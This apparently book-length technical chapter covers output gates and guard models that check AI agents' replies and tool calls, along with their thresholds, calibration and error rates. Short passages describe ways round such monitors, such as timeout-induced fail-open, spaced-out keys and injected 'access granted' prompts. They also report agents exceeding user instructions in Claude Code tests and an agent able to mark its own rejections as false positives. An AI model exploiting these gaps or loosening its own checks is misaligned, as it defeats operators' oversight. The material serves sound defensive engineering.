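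This is a modest improvement. A detection counts as "on time" if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so when text is streamed live, the user may already have read most of that sentence. In 91% of the examples, the first unsafe sentence was also the first sentence of the reply, so the test provides little evidence about replies that go wrong near the end.

Earlier warnings still bring more false alarms. When the researchers used the worst of the sixteen continuations as the target instead of the average, StreamGuard flagged 95.1% on time, but its false positives rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. With the most harmless continuation as the target, it flagged 82.5% on time, with 4.1% false positives.

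StreamGuard is fast enough to check every token. A check took between 2.4 and 9.5 ms, depending on the model's size, while the faster of the two text-writing models in the test needed 9.8 ms per token. If a check takes r and a token takes g, the number of extra tokens that go out before the verdict is roughly:

max(0, ⌈r/g⌉ − 1)

The brackets mean rounding up. The result is zero for every pair tested. If the check took 36 ms and the writer still took 9.8 ms per token, three more tokens would get through. The gate can prevent this by holding each token until its check finishes, but if the guard model is slower than the writer, the text then appears at the guard model's pace.

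Stopping a reply for what it was probably going to contain seems odd. The forecast depends on how four other models would have continued, and the agent might have been about to add a warning or refuse. A sensible compromise would be to hold the rest of the reply when the forecast is high and check it whole.

For the refund desk, holding the whole reply from the start looks better than any of these methods. The replies are short, the agent may spend longer looking up payments than writing, and a wrong amount can appear anywhere in the text. Sentence-by-sentence release makes more sense for long answers, where the wait would annoy users and the danger is a harmful subject that can be detected early.

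### When the assessor doesn't answer in time

The assessor may not return a verdict if its server is down or overloaded, so the operator has to set a time limit and decide what the gate does if no verdict arrives in time.

If the filter is down or too slow, Azure's service by default completes the request without filtering, according to Microsoft's 2024 documentation. The response carries the same success code as a normal one, and the only sign of the failure is an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". Code that ignores this object will display the reply as if it had passed the filter, but developers who would rather hold unchecked replies can look for the object and withhold the text.

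The monitor in *KAIROS* holds messages by default. When SentGuard's guard model returns an answer with no valid label, the software searches the first line for keywords. This recovers some verdicts, but a careless search for "safe" would also match "unsafe".

The reason to release replies unchecked when the assessor fails is to keep the whole service from shutting down. Suppose the assessor fails for an hour in which the agents write 1,000 replies, ten of them unacceptable. Releasing everything sends out the ten bad replies, while holding everything delays the 990 good ones. Releasing is defensible if the bad replies are merely rude, but probably not if they promise money, as Air Canada's chatbot did.

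That calculation also assumes that the unchecked replies are typical, which they may not be when the assessor is slow rather than down. Long and unusual messages take longest to check, and someone who learns that messages go out unchecked when the check is slow has a reason to make the agent write a very long one. An attacker could also exploit holding by overloading the assessor until no replies get through, but the operator would notice that sooner.

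The more often a gate checks a reply, the more its default action after a timeout matters. If one check in 1,000 times out, a gate that checks once per reply has a timeout in 0.1% of replies. A gate that checks sixteen chunks per reply has one in about 1.6%, and if it holds text by default, those replies stop partway through.

An operator can set different defaults for different messages. A fixed rule that runs on the coordinator itself could release replies with no amounts, dates or promises and hold the rest while the gate retries the assessor. The hold needs its own time limit, after which the gate either escalates the message or tells the customer the answer is delayed. Otherwise a held reply could sit in the buffer indefinitely.

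## Assessing a message: rules, guard models and scores

When an assessor does return a result in time, the result's usefulness depends on how well the assessor suits the danger. A pattern that matches credit card numbers won't catch a false promise, and neither will a model trained to detect violence. To combine assessors sensibly, an operator needs to know what each one takes as input, what it computes and which errors it can't detect.

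### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares the draft with a pattern or a record and returns a match or no match. It takes almost no compute, and the same draft always gets the same result.

Pattern matching works well for credentials because they have a fixed format. An Amazon access key, for example, can start with the letters AKIA, followed by 16 capital letters or digits, which is written as the pattern `AKIA[A-Z0-9]{16}`. *How it works*, the documentation for a code-security tool, lists this pattern along with others for GitHub tokens and the header line of a private key. A rule for internal addresses can similarly look for any address beginning with 192.168, a range reserved for private networks.

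A gate that catches a leaked key can leak it again by copying the draft into its log. grith's *dlp-gate*, the documentation for a filter on agents' outgoing data, describes how the software avoids this by masking the secret in its own records with the patterns used to detect it.

Rules fail when the form of a text doesn't match its meaning. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, recall that in 1996 residents of Scunthorpe, England, couldn't sign up for AOL because a profanity filter matched four letters in the town's name. Rules can just as easily miss text they should catch. A ledger rule that searches for a dollar sign will pass "your refund is four hundred dollars", and a rule that matches the pattern of a key will miss one with a space after every character. The operator can add a rule for each case but has to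 think of the case first.

### Guard models with set categories

A guard model can recognise a threat or an insult in wording that nobody anticipated. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and accepts text and images. According to Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card*, it can classify a user's prompt or a model's response, and it generates text that labels the content safe or unsafe and lists any categories it violates.

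Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documents a call to the previous version, Llama Guard 3. The software places the conversation in a template that lists 14 hazard categories, from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the category codes. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that the probability the model assigns to the first token of its answer can serve as a score. An operator can then apply a threshold to this score instead of using the label.

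The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard model with eight categories for responses. In addition to "safe" and "unsafe", the model has a third label, "controversial", for content that some applications would accept and others wouldn't. The team found that doubling the share of safe training examples made the model more permissive about borderline cases. They therefore trained pairs of models on different mixes of examples, one strict and one loose, and labelled an example controversial when the two disagreed. An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

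The choice of mode greatly affects the model's score. On one set of user prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The order reversed because the people who labelled the two sets had applied different standards. The team's published averages use whichever mode did better on each set, a choice an operator can't make without labelled messages of their own.

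Neither mode helps the refund desk, because Qwen3Guard's categories, like StreamSafe's, don't cover a wrong refund amount. The closest category covers false information about government actions, historical events and public figures.

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested how well guard models judge whether an agent's recorded steps comply with a written policy. Neither Llama Guard 4 nor Llama Guard 2 was really applying the policy. Llama Guard 4 was right in 42.39% of cases, with an F1 of 59.54, which is exactly the F1 a model would get by always giving the same answer if that answer were correct in 42.39% of cases. Llama Guard 2 was right more often, at 57.53%, but its F1 was close to zero, as it would be for a model that nearly always gives the opposite answer.

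### Models that work from the operator's policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two guard models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which never receive the policy itself. A traditional classifier has to infer the rules from thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, so someone has to retrain it if the rules change.

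gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy together with the message, writes out its reasoning and then gives a conclusion. In the setup that Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* documents, the policy goes into the system message, and an added instruction makes the reply end with VIOLATION or SAFE so that software can extract the verdict. The refund desk's policy could say that a reply may promise only the amount in the attached ledger entry. If the coordinator attaches the entry, the model has what it needs to catch the $400.

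How well it does this is less clear. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The 120b model did so for 46.3% of texts and the 20b model for 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking. These figures understate how accurately the models apply individual policies, because a single mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. A model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

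OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that writing out the reasoning takes time and computing power. The reasoning can also misstate the policy, so an operator shouldn't treat it as a reliable account of why a message failed.

A third weakness is that the models may follow instructions inside the messages they judge, which matters if an attacker can plant text in a draft. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, a use it advises against, and in one test a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The smaller model resisted in 51.2% of cases, while the ordinary model it was based on resisted in 63.9%. The test didn't involve classifying content, but it gives no reason to think that training a model to judge messages also teaches it to ignore instructions inside them.

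Newer models avoid the slow reasoning step. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, turn the policy into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" Their model has 3 billion parameters and doesn't write an explanation. The software takes the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no", z_yes and z_no, and computes:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

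If z_yes is 1.5 and z_no is 0.5, then s is about 0.73. With the default threshold of 0.5, that counts as a yes.

The team trained Shieldstral to pay attention to the question by pairing the same text with two similar questions that have different answers. For example, a text about setting fire to a house while people sleep gets "yes" for a question about physical violence and "no" for a question about a neighbouring category. On standard safety tests, Shieldstral matched gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with an average F1 of 84.9%. On a test of unfamiliar categories, it scored 91.3%, against 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which was slower but could reason about each policy. Language models wrote that test, and its categories are also kinds of harm.

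If a policy has thirty rules, asking one question per pass takes thirty passes for each message. Some recent models, including Ponak and colleagues' PolicyLM, return scores for several categories at once. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), which announces a competing model, warns that when an ordinary language model gets several questions in one prompt, its answer to one can affect its answer to another. Zentropi trained its own model to reduce this, but still suggests asking uncertain questions again separately before a sensitive action. It also says that no calibration suits every platform, because their content differs. A score of 0.73 therefore doesn't mean that 73% of the refund desk's messages with that score break the rules, and the operator has to check the actual rate on its own messages.

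Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 scored 0.045, CoPE-B-S1 0.766 and GPT-5.4 0.777 on the company's benchmark for how faithfully models follow a supplied policy. A company's own benchmark is weak evidence that its product beats a close rival, but the gap between Llama Guard 4 and the other two models is so large that it probably reflects a real difference in kind.

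### Does the model use the policy?

A guard model that accepts a policy may still base its verdicts mostly on its training. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for this in *LPG*. They took messages that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy and asked for a new verdict. Since the messages no longer broke any rule, a model applying the policy should have changed its verdict to "safe".

Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply supplied policies, did so in only 36%. It apparently kept flagging messages because they resembled ones it had learned to flag.

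The order of the rules also mattered, although it shouldn't. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.65% in the original order to an average of 74.23% over the tested orderings. Li, Zhao and Xiao were developing a rival guard model, which gave them a reason to look for such faults, and they tested only a few models. Still, any operator can repeat the deletion test in an afternoon. If the refund desk removes its ban on promising compensation and the assessor still rejects every such promise, rewriting the policy won't have much effect on what the gate does.

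### A scoring gate, worked through

A single verdict hides how serious each problem is. Springdrift, the long-running agent system, breaks the judgement into features such as "no credentials" or "professional tone". Each has an importance, and a language model scores its magnitude, meaning how far the message departs from what the operator wants. For *n* features, with 5 as the highest value of both importance and magnitude, the score is:

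D′ = Σ (importance × magnitude) / (5 × 5 × n)

Brady gives two examples, a report ready for delivery and an email containing debugging output.

| Feature | Importance | Report: magnitude | Report: product | Email: magnitude | Email: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced claims | 5 | 1 | 5 | not scored | |
| Causal accuracy | 4 | 1 | 4 | not scored | |
| Data currency | 3 | 2 | 6 | not scored | |
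| No credentials | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No internal URLs | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| No system internals | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Professional tone | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Recipient suitability | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Sum | | | 22 | | 64 |
| Divisor | | | 8 × 25 = 200 | | 5 × 25 = 125 |
| Score | | | 0.11 | | 0.51 |

By default, the gate accepts messages that score below 0.35, returns those from 0.35 to just under 0.55 for revision, and rejects the rest. The report scores 0.11, so the gate accepts it. The email agent has stricter limits of 0.30 and 0.50, so the gate rejects the email, which scores 0.51. Under the default limits, it would have returned the email for revision.

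Because the score is a sum, a report with one serious fault can still pass. If the report also contained a working password, and "no credentials" got the full magnitude of 5, that would add 25 points, for a score of 47/200, or 0.235, and the gate would accept it. Checking more features can also lower a score. If the email had also been checked on the report's three extra features and had no faults there, its score would have been 64/200, or 0.32, which is below the default limit for revision. A sum works for faults that are tolerable in small amounts, like a slightly casual tone, but a leaked password isn't one of them, so Springdrift's fixed rule against credentials in email is worth having alongside the score.

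### Priority rules for borderline cases

Once a score reaches the lower threshold, Springdrift applies a second set of rules, which Brady adapted from a modern book on Stoic ethics. These rules use no language model and compare what the agent has been asked to do with commitments that the operator wrote in advance. Each side's claims have a level, such as ethical (6000), legal (5000), professional (2000) or operational (100), and a strength, which is required, advisable or indifferent. A claim at a higher level overrides one at a lower level, the stronger claim takes precedence when the levels are equal, and nothing overrides a required ethical commitment.

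Eight further rules turn these conflicts into a verdict, and the first that applies decides it. In Brady's example, someone asks the agent to send a client a report that the operator hasn't reviewed. The request counts as a professional requirement, but the operator's authority over such documents counts as a legal one, so the gate blocks the report. The log lists every rule that applied, which is more useful to someone investigating a blocked message than a score of 0.51 alone.

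These eight rules can make a verdict stricter but not more lenient. They run only on messages whose score has reached the lower threshold, and one of them requires a revision for every such message. So a harmless message that the language model scored too harshly can't be released at this stage.

Brady checked all 7,056 pairs of possible claims and found that the rules always produced an answer, and always the same answer for the same pair. This is an advantage over a language model's judgement, but it doesn't show whether the answers are good. The scores that trigger the rules still come from a language model.

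### Present operators and autonomous messages

When the operator is typing to the agent, Springdrift's output gate applies only fixed rules, because the operator will read the reply and can judge it. The gate uses the full scoring and the priority rules when the agent acts on a schedule or answers email, because there may be no one watching and the recipient may be an outsider.

Brady made this split after a single false positive, not a systematic test. The reasoning seems right for a system whose user is also its operator. It doesn't apply to a support desk, where the customer is present but can't know that her refund is $40 and not $400. A company that copied the design should treat customer chats like autonomous messages.

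Over 23 days, Springdrift's gates made 4,835 evaluations of inputs, tool calls and outputs. They called for revision 594 times (12%) and rejection 1,208 times (25%), a combined 37%. Brady attributes the high rate to active development, since the thresholds were still changing, models from several providers were being tried out, and for part of the period the output gate applied its full evaluation to everything.

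That explanation is plausible, but the totals can't confirm it because they don't separate the three gates or show how many rejections were mistakes. They also come from one deployment with one user, so they are a poor guide to how often another company's gate would intervene.

Springdrift can also tighten its own thresholds. If a monitoring component finds repeated rejections, it may multiply all the thresholds by 0.85, which lowers 0.35 to about 0.30 and 0.55 to about 0.47. This makes sense if the agent is misbehaving, but if the gate is at fault, it will produce even more wrongful rejections. To reduce this risk, the monitor ignores rejections that the agent has marked as false positives, but that gives the agent some influence over how strict the gate is.

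### What past replies add

All these assessors do better with relevant information, and for some messages other information is more relevant than the policy. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, studied replies that a language model had drafted for Stanford clinicians to send to patients. They tested whether an assessor would find more errors if it could see how clinicians had answered similar questions.

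Both versions of the assessor received the patient's message, the draft and details from the medical record. The second version also received up to five earlier exchanges. To find these, the software searched an archive of clinicians' replies, kept those from the same physician, department and specialty, and ranked them by how similar the patient's original message was to the new one. The assessor first decided whether the draft contained an error and then chose from 59 error codes.

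The researchers ran both versions on 1,570 messages. A physician independently labelled 100 of them, half of which the assessor had flagged. Precision is the share of reported errors that were real, and recall is the share of real errors that the assessor reported.

| | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.227 | 0.440 |
| Recall | 0.294 | 0.578 |
| Exact match with the physician's labels | 33 of 100 messages | 50 of 100 messages |

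Both measures nearly doubled, which is unusual because a change that catches more errors often raises more false alarms too. The past replies seem to have shown the assessor what a normal answer looks like. Without them, it often flagged instructions as ambiguous or conflicting in drafts the physician considered clear.

The better version still wasn't accurate enough to work alone. Of its 134 error reports, 75 were wrong, and it missed 43 of the 102 errors that the physician found. A report counted as correct only if it gave the exact error code, so in some of these failures the assessor detected a problem but misnamed it. When errors were grouped into five broad types, precision was 0.595 and recall was 0.644. The answer key was also only one physician's opinion.

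Both versions did badly on violations of the clinic's workflow, such as how staff should route a request. Chen and colleagues point out that clinics often don't write these procedures down. A past reply may hint at the procedure, but the assessor didn't always pick up the hint. Past replies can also mislead. If a support team has been giving customers the wrong refund deadline for months, the archive will make it look normal.

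### Why omissions are harder to detect

Suppose the billing agent correctly writes that the customer was charged twice in March and will get $40 back. It doesn't mention that she was charged twice because she has two subscriptions, or that both will renew in April. Every statement in the reply matches the records, but she'll be overcharged again.

An assessor can catch a wrong statement by comparing something in the text, such as "$400", with the ledger. An omission leaves no text to compare, so the assessor has to work out what a complete reply to this customer would contain and then find what is missing. That is close to redoing the agent's job, and it requires facts that may appear in neither the draft nor the question.

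It is also hard to decide when an omission counts as an error, because any reply leaves out nearly everything that is true about an account. An assessor has to check for omissions to catch the message about the $40, but if it flags every missing detail, it will constantly reject good replies.

Chen and colleagues found weak evidence that people have the same difficulty. The 132 drafts that clinicians used, out of 1,570, averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in the drafts they discarded. But a few kinds of error were slightly more common in the used drafts, including failures to escalate a patient's care and missing advice on when to seek help. These differences were about one percentage point or less, and the used drafts contained only 36 errors, so a few messages could account for them. Chen and colleagues still offer a convincing explanation, which is that a busy clinician has to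 stop answering the patient's question and run through a separate checklist to spot such an omission.

An operator can give the assessor that checklist. The operator can ask a model like Shieldstral, "Does this reply say whether the customer will be charged again?", and can write a fixed rule that requires every refund notice to include a date. The assessor can then look for omissions, but only those that someone at the company has already thought of.

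## How often gates err: thresholds, base rates and two-stage checks

An assessor with a good policy and a good checklist still makes mistakes, but the operator can influence which kind by adjusting the threshold. Raising it makes the gate flag fewer messages, which reduces false positives but increases misses. Lowering it does the reverse.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, measured how much a strict threshold can reduce detection. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason about a text and then label it safe or unsafe. The table gives the model's average results over nine test sets.

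| Safe texts wrongly flagged | Unsafe texts caught |
|---|---|
| 15.3% (default threshold of 0.5) | 76.9% |
| 5% | 46.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% |
| 1% | 13.8% |

If customers won't tolerate more than one wrongful block per 100 good messages, this guard model misses 86% of unsafe messages. An operator who saw only the first row might think the model was decent.

Without the written reasoning, the same kind of model caught 40.0% at the 1% limit, even though it classified fewer texts correctly overall. Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1, including the wrong ones. In one example, a model's estimate of the probability that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. When mistakes score as high as correct detections, no threshold can separate them. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found an extreme case in which 99.8% of a reasoning guard model's scores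 were 0 or 1.

Using a model's stated confidence as the score is also a bad idea. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, with its reasoning switched off. At the 1% limit, it caught 10.0% of unsafe texts using its stated confidence and 30.6% using the probability it assigned to the label.

### A cost rule for the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a message is unacceptable, C_miss the cost of releasing an unacceptable message, and C_block the cost of blocking an acceptable one. The gate should act when:

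p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

Suppose a false promise costs the refund desk $400, and blocking a correct notice costs $4 in staff time and annoyance. The gate should then block any message whose chance of containing a false promise is above 4/404, or about 1%. It will stop some messages that are almost 99% likely to be fine, because a miss costs 100 times as much as a wrongful block. If the danger is only a slightly rude reply and the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50%.

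A single threshold for every danger is a poor choice. Different verdicts also need different thresholds, because withholding a good message usually harms the customer more than briefly delaying it.

The rule depends on inputs that can be hard to estimate. An operator can roughly estimate the cost of a wrong refund, but it's much harder to quantify the harm of a reply that encourages self-harm. The rule also works only if p is a real probability, and a guard model's score often isn't one.

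### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on the base rate. Let π be the base rate, d the share of unacceptable messages that the gate flags, and f the share of acceptable ones that it flags. Of all messages, a share πd are bad and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f are good and flagged. Bayes' rule therefore gives:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

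SentGuard has an average detection rate of 90.5% and an average false-positive rate of 7.41%. If 1 message in 1,000 were bad, a million messages would include 1,000 bad ones, of which the gate would catch 905 and miss 95. It would also flag 7.41% of the 999,000 good messages, or about 74,000. Only about 1.2% of its roughly 75,000 flags would be correct.

The same error rates look very different at other base rates:

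| Base rate | Share of flags that are correct | Wrong flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| 43% (as in the StreamSafe test set) | 90% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 58% | 0.7 |
| 1% | 11% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 82 |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 819 |

The two SentGuard figures cover different parts of the response, because Yu and colleagues counted detections only in the first two sentences but false positives anywhere. This difference hardly matters, because with 1 bad message in 1,000, even a gate that caught every bad message would have a precision of only 1.3%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 7.41% to about 0.09%.

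This argument comes from computer security. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so only 1 record in 50,000 is part of an attack. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every attack must wrongly flag no more than about 1 harmless record in 100,000. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that rate.

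A gate can be useful even when 99% of its flags are wrong. In the SentGuard example, about one in 9,700 of the messages it doesn't flag is bad, compared with one in 1,000 before the check. There are 82 wrong flags for each correct one, so blocking every flagged message is worthwhile if a miss does more than 82 times as much harm as a wrongful block. The refund desk, where that ratio is 100, would benefit slightly from blocking them all. Most operators would do better to check flagged messages again before deciding whether to block them.

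### Turning scores into probabilities

A guard model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort the model's verdicts into groups by confidence and compute:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b, N is the total, acc(b) is the share of the group's verdicts that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. A model that is 90% confident about a group of messages but right about 80% of them has an error of 10 percentage points for that group.

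*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* applied this measure to guard models in 2024, and current models still have large errors. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an average error of 8.75 percentage points for their own guard model and 13.84 for Qwen3Guard. Na reports 4.3 for another new model, on different test data.

A common repair is temperature scaling, which *UniGuard* (2026) describes as dividing the model's raw scores by a number T, chosen on labelled examples. In Shieldstral's formula, raw scores of 1.5 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no" give 0.73 without scaling and 0.62 with T = 2. Na reduced the error from 4.3 to 1.5 points this way. For a yes-or-no verdict, scaling doesn't change how messages rank, so the gate can't catch more bad messages at the same false-positive rate. It only makes the scores easier to use in a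 cost rule.

Another repair, contextual calibration, has the model classify a meaningless text such as "N/A". If the model scores "safe" or "unsafe" higher, the software corrects its later scores for that bias.

Neither method makes a score right for live traffic if the labelled examples have a different base rate. Lek and colleagues compute their model's probabilities on the assumption that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. To correct such a probability for a base rate π, an operator can convert it to odds, p/(1 − p), and multiply:

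live odds = odds at equal base rates × π / (1 − π)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If 1 message in 1,000 is bad, the live odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. That is just below the refund desk's 1% threshold, although 0.9 sounds like near certainty.

The correction assumes that bad messages in live traffic resemble those in the test set. It also requires the base rate, which Lek and colleagues note is often unknown. Labelling a random sample of live messages gives an estimate, but the sample has to be large. If 1 message in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no bad messages.

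### Harmless messages that sound dangerous

False-positive rates can be much higher for particular subjects than on average. Lek and colleagues tested guard models on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Granite Guardian 2B, a small guard model, flagged 72% of them, WildGuard about 23%, the largest Qwen3Guard model 20% and Llama Guard 4 about 7%.

A filter that flags few harmless prompts can still perform poorly on safety tests. ShieldGemma 27B flagged only 2% of the harmless prompts, but its average F1 on the ordinary safety tests was 36 out of 100, the lowest of the large models in the comparison. The team's own model flagged 12% of the harmless prompts and had the highest average F1, at 85.

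These were users' prompts rather than agents' replies, but a pest-control company's support agent would regularly write about killing mosquitoes. A customer's question can also affect the verdict on an acceptable reply. Lek and colleagues found that the prompt changed the verdict on the response in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other models, compared with 6% for their own model.

### Specialist subjects and other languages

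The refund desk needs an assessor that can tell whether the records support a reply. Chegini and colleagues tested a model trained for a similar task, which received a question, some documents and an answer, and judged whether the documents supported the answer. Its results varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Supported answers wrongly flagged | Unsupported answers caught | Caught with wrong flags limited to 1% |
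|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 4.2% | 95.6% | 57.4% |
| Medical research | 11.6% | 85.0% | 20.6% |
| Finance | 36.2% | 76.0% | 5.0% |

A bank that chose this model for its Covid-19 results would find that, at the default threshold, the gate flagged more than a third of correct answers about finance. A threshold that prevented this would let 95% of the unsupported answers through.

General-purpose models can also be poor screeners in a specialist field. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested five of them on stand-ins for biological toxins and on harmless cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 1 of 100 hazards, while DeepSeek-v4-flash caught 78% but also flagged 18% of the harmless cases. The other three caught between 2% and 38% of the hazards and flagged none of the harmless cases. These differences are far too large to be chance, even though the samples are small and exclude cases in which a model declined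 to answer or failed. Claude Opus 4.8's result, for example, covers only 29 hazards.

An operator should also measure errors separately for each language. Suppose 95% of a company's messages are in English, with a false-positive rate of 1%, and 5% are in Portuguese, with a rate of 20%. The overall rate is just under 2%, which looks fine, but the gate blocks one in five good Portuguese messages.

### Two checks in a row

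An operator can reduce false positives by checking flagged messages again with a slower, more careful assessor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports results for such a design. Claude Code is a coding agent, and auto mode checks its tool calls, not its messages to the user. Fixed rules let low-risk actions through, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. The rest go to a language model:

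1. The model gives a one-word answer, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
2. If it would block the action, the model gets the same material again and reasons before deciding. Only this second answer can block the action.

The model gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

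| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

More misses are an unavoidable risk of this design. The second stage can clear an action that the first flagged, but it can't catch one that the first let through. If d₁ and f₁ are the first stage's detection and false-positive rates, and d₂ and f₂ are the shares of flagged bad and good actions that the second stage also blocks, then:

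d = d₁ × d₂ and f = f₁ × f₂

Based on the published rates, the second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions and about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged.

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. In a million actions, the first stage alone would catch 934 dangerous ones and block about 84,900 harmless ones, so 1.1% of its blocks would be right. Both stages together would catch 830 dangerous actions and block about 4,000 harmless ones, raising that share to 17%. Adding the second stage therefore lets through 104 more dangerous actions and spares about 80,900 harmless ones. By the cost rule, it is worth adding unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a wrongful block.

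The 17% miss rate rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, one user had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. A refund desk could have the same trouble if its assessor accepts a manager's vague "sort this out for her" as approval for a $400 refund.

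Reasoning reduced false positives here, although it hurt the classifier that Chegini and colleagues tested at strict thresholds. The models and tasks were different, so the results don't really conflict. Anthropic doesn't report how the first stage would have done alone with a stricter threshold, so it's unclear how much of the improvement required a second stage.

### What the second check costs

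Running the slow check only on flagged messages saves a lot of time. Na timed two guard models on one graphics processor. The reasoning model wrote about 238 tokens per verdict and took 10.1 seconds, while the model that only scores took 0.07 seconds. If the fast model checked every message and passed 8.5% of them to the slow one, the average check would take about 0.9 seconds. Most customers would notice no delay, but about one in twelve would wait ten seconds.

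Little has been published about the cost in production. Anthropic says in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the check uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call and that it has stopped charging subscribers for them. It gives no figure for the computing cost.

Another approach is to recheck the messages about which the first assessor is least confident, whether or not it flagged them. Unlike rechecking only flagged messages, this can recover some misses. When Na set aside the less confident half of the verdicts, the error rate on the other half was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% overall. The error rate on the half set aside must have been about 29%, so a second check would be most useful there. This approach depends on good calibration, because mistakes made with high confidence aren't rechecked.

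### The same gate on different work

Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with a clear goal but vague limits on what the agent could change. The classifier checked 160 actions, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 31.9% of the authorised ones. Over all 253 actions, including file edits that bypass the classifier, the miss rate was 81.0%.

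Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between these results and Anthropic's to the different workload, which seems right. Anthropic measured false positives on its employees' ordinary work, most of which is presumably easy to judge, while the outside test used deliberately hard cases. A company whose users often give vague instructions should expect results between the two, but it can't predict where from either test.

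Error rates also change as developers update the gate. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks had fallen from 12% to 7% after it changed the classifier, but warned against treating 7% as the rate on real traffic. It also found that the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did.

An operator can get better figures by running the gate on live messages without letting it block anything, then having people label a sample of its verdicts. Labelling a few hundred flagged messages gives a fair estimate of precision. Misses are much harder to count because, with SentGuard's rates and 1 bad message in 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would contain about one. A sample weighted towards risky messages, such as those that mention money, would contain more.

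### Errors over a long conversation

The chance of a false alarm grows over a long conversation, just as it does when a gate checks one reply many times. If errors are independent, a gate with a false-positive rate of 0.4% has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.996^50) of wrongly blocking at least one of 50 acceptable messages. At SentGuard's rate of 7.41%, the chance is 98%. To keep it below 1% over 50 messages, the gate would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02%.

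In practice, errors cluster around certain customers. A customer with an unusual name or a pest-control business may trigger the same mistake repeatedly, while most customers never have a problem. The gate therefore interrupts fewer conversations than the formula predicts, but the affected customers have a much worse experience.

Anthropic reports that at Gusto, one of its customers, about 10% of auto mode sessions include a blocked action. Users may therefore run into a gate this often even though it seldom blocks any individual action. Some of the blocks were presumably right, so the 10% figure isn't a false-positive rate.

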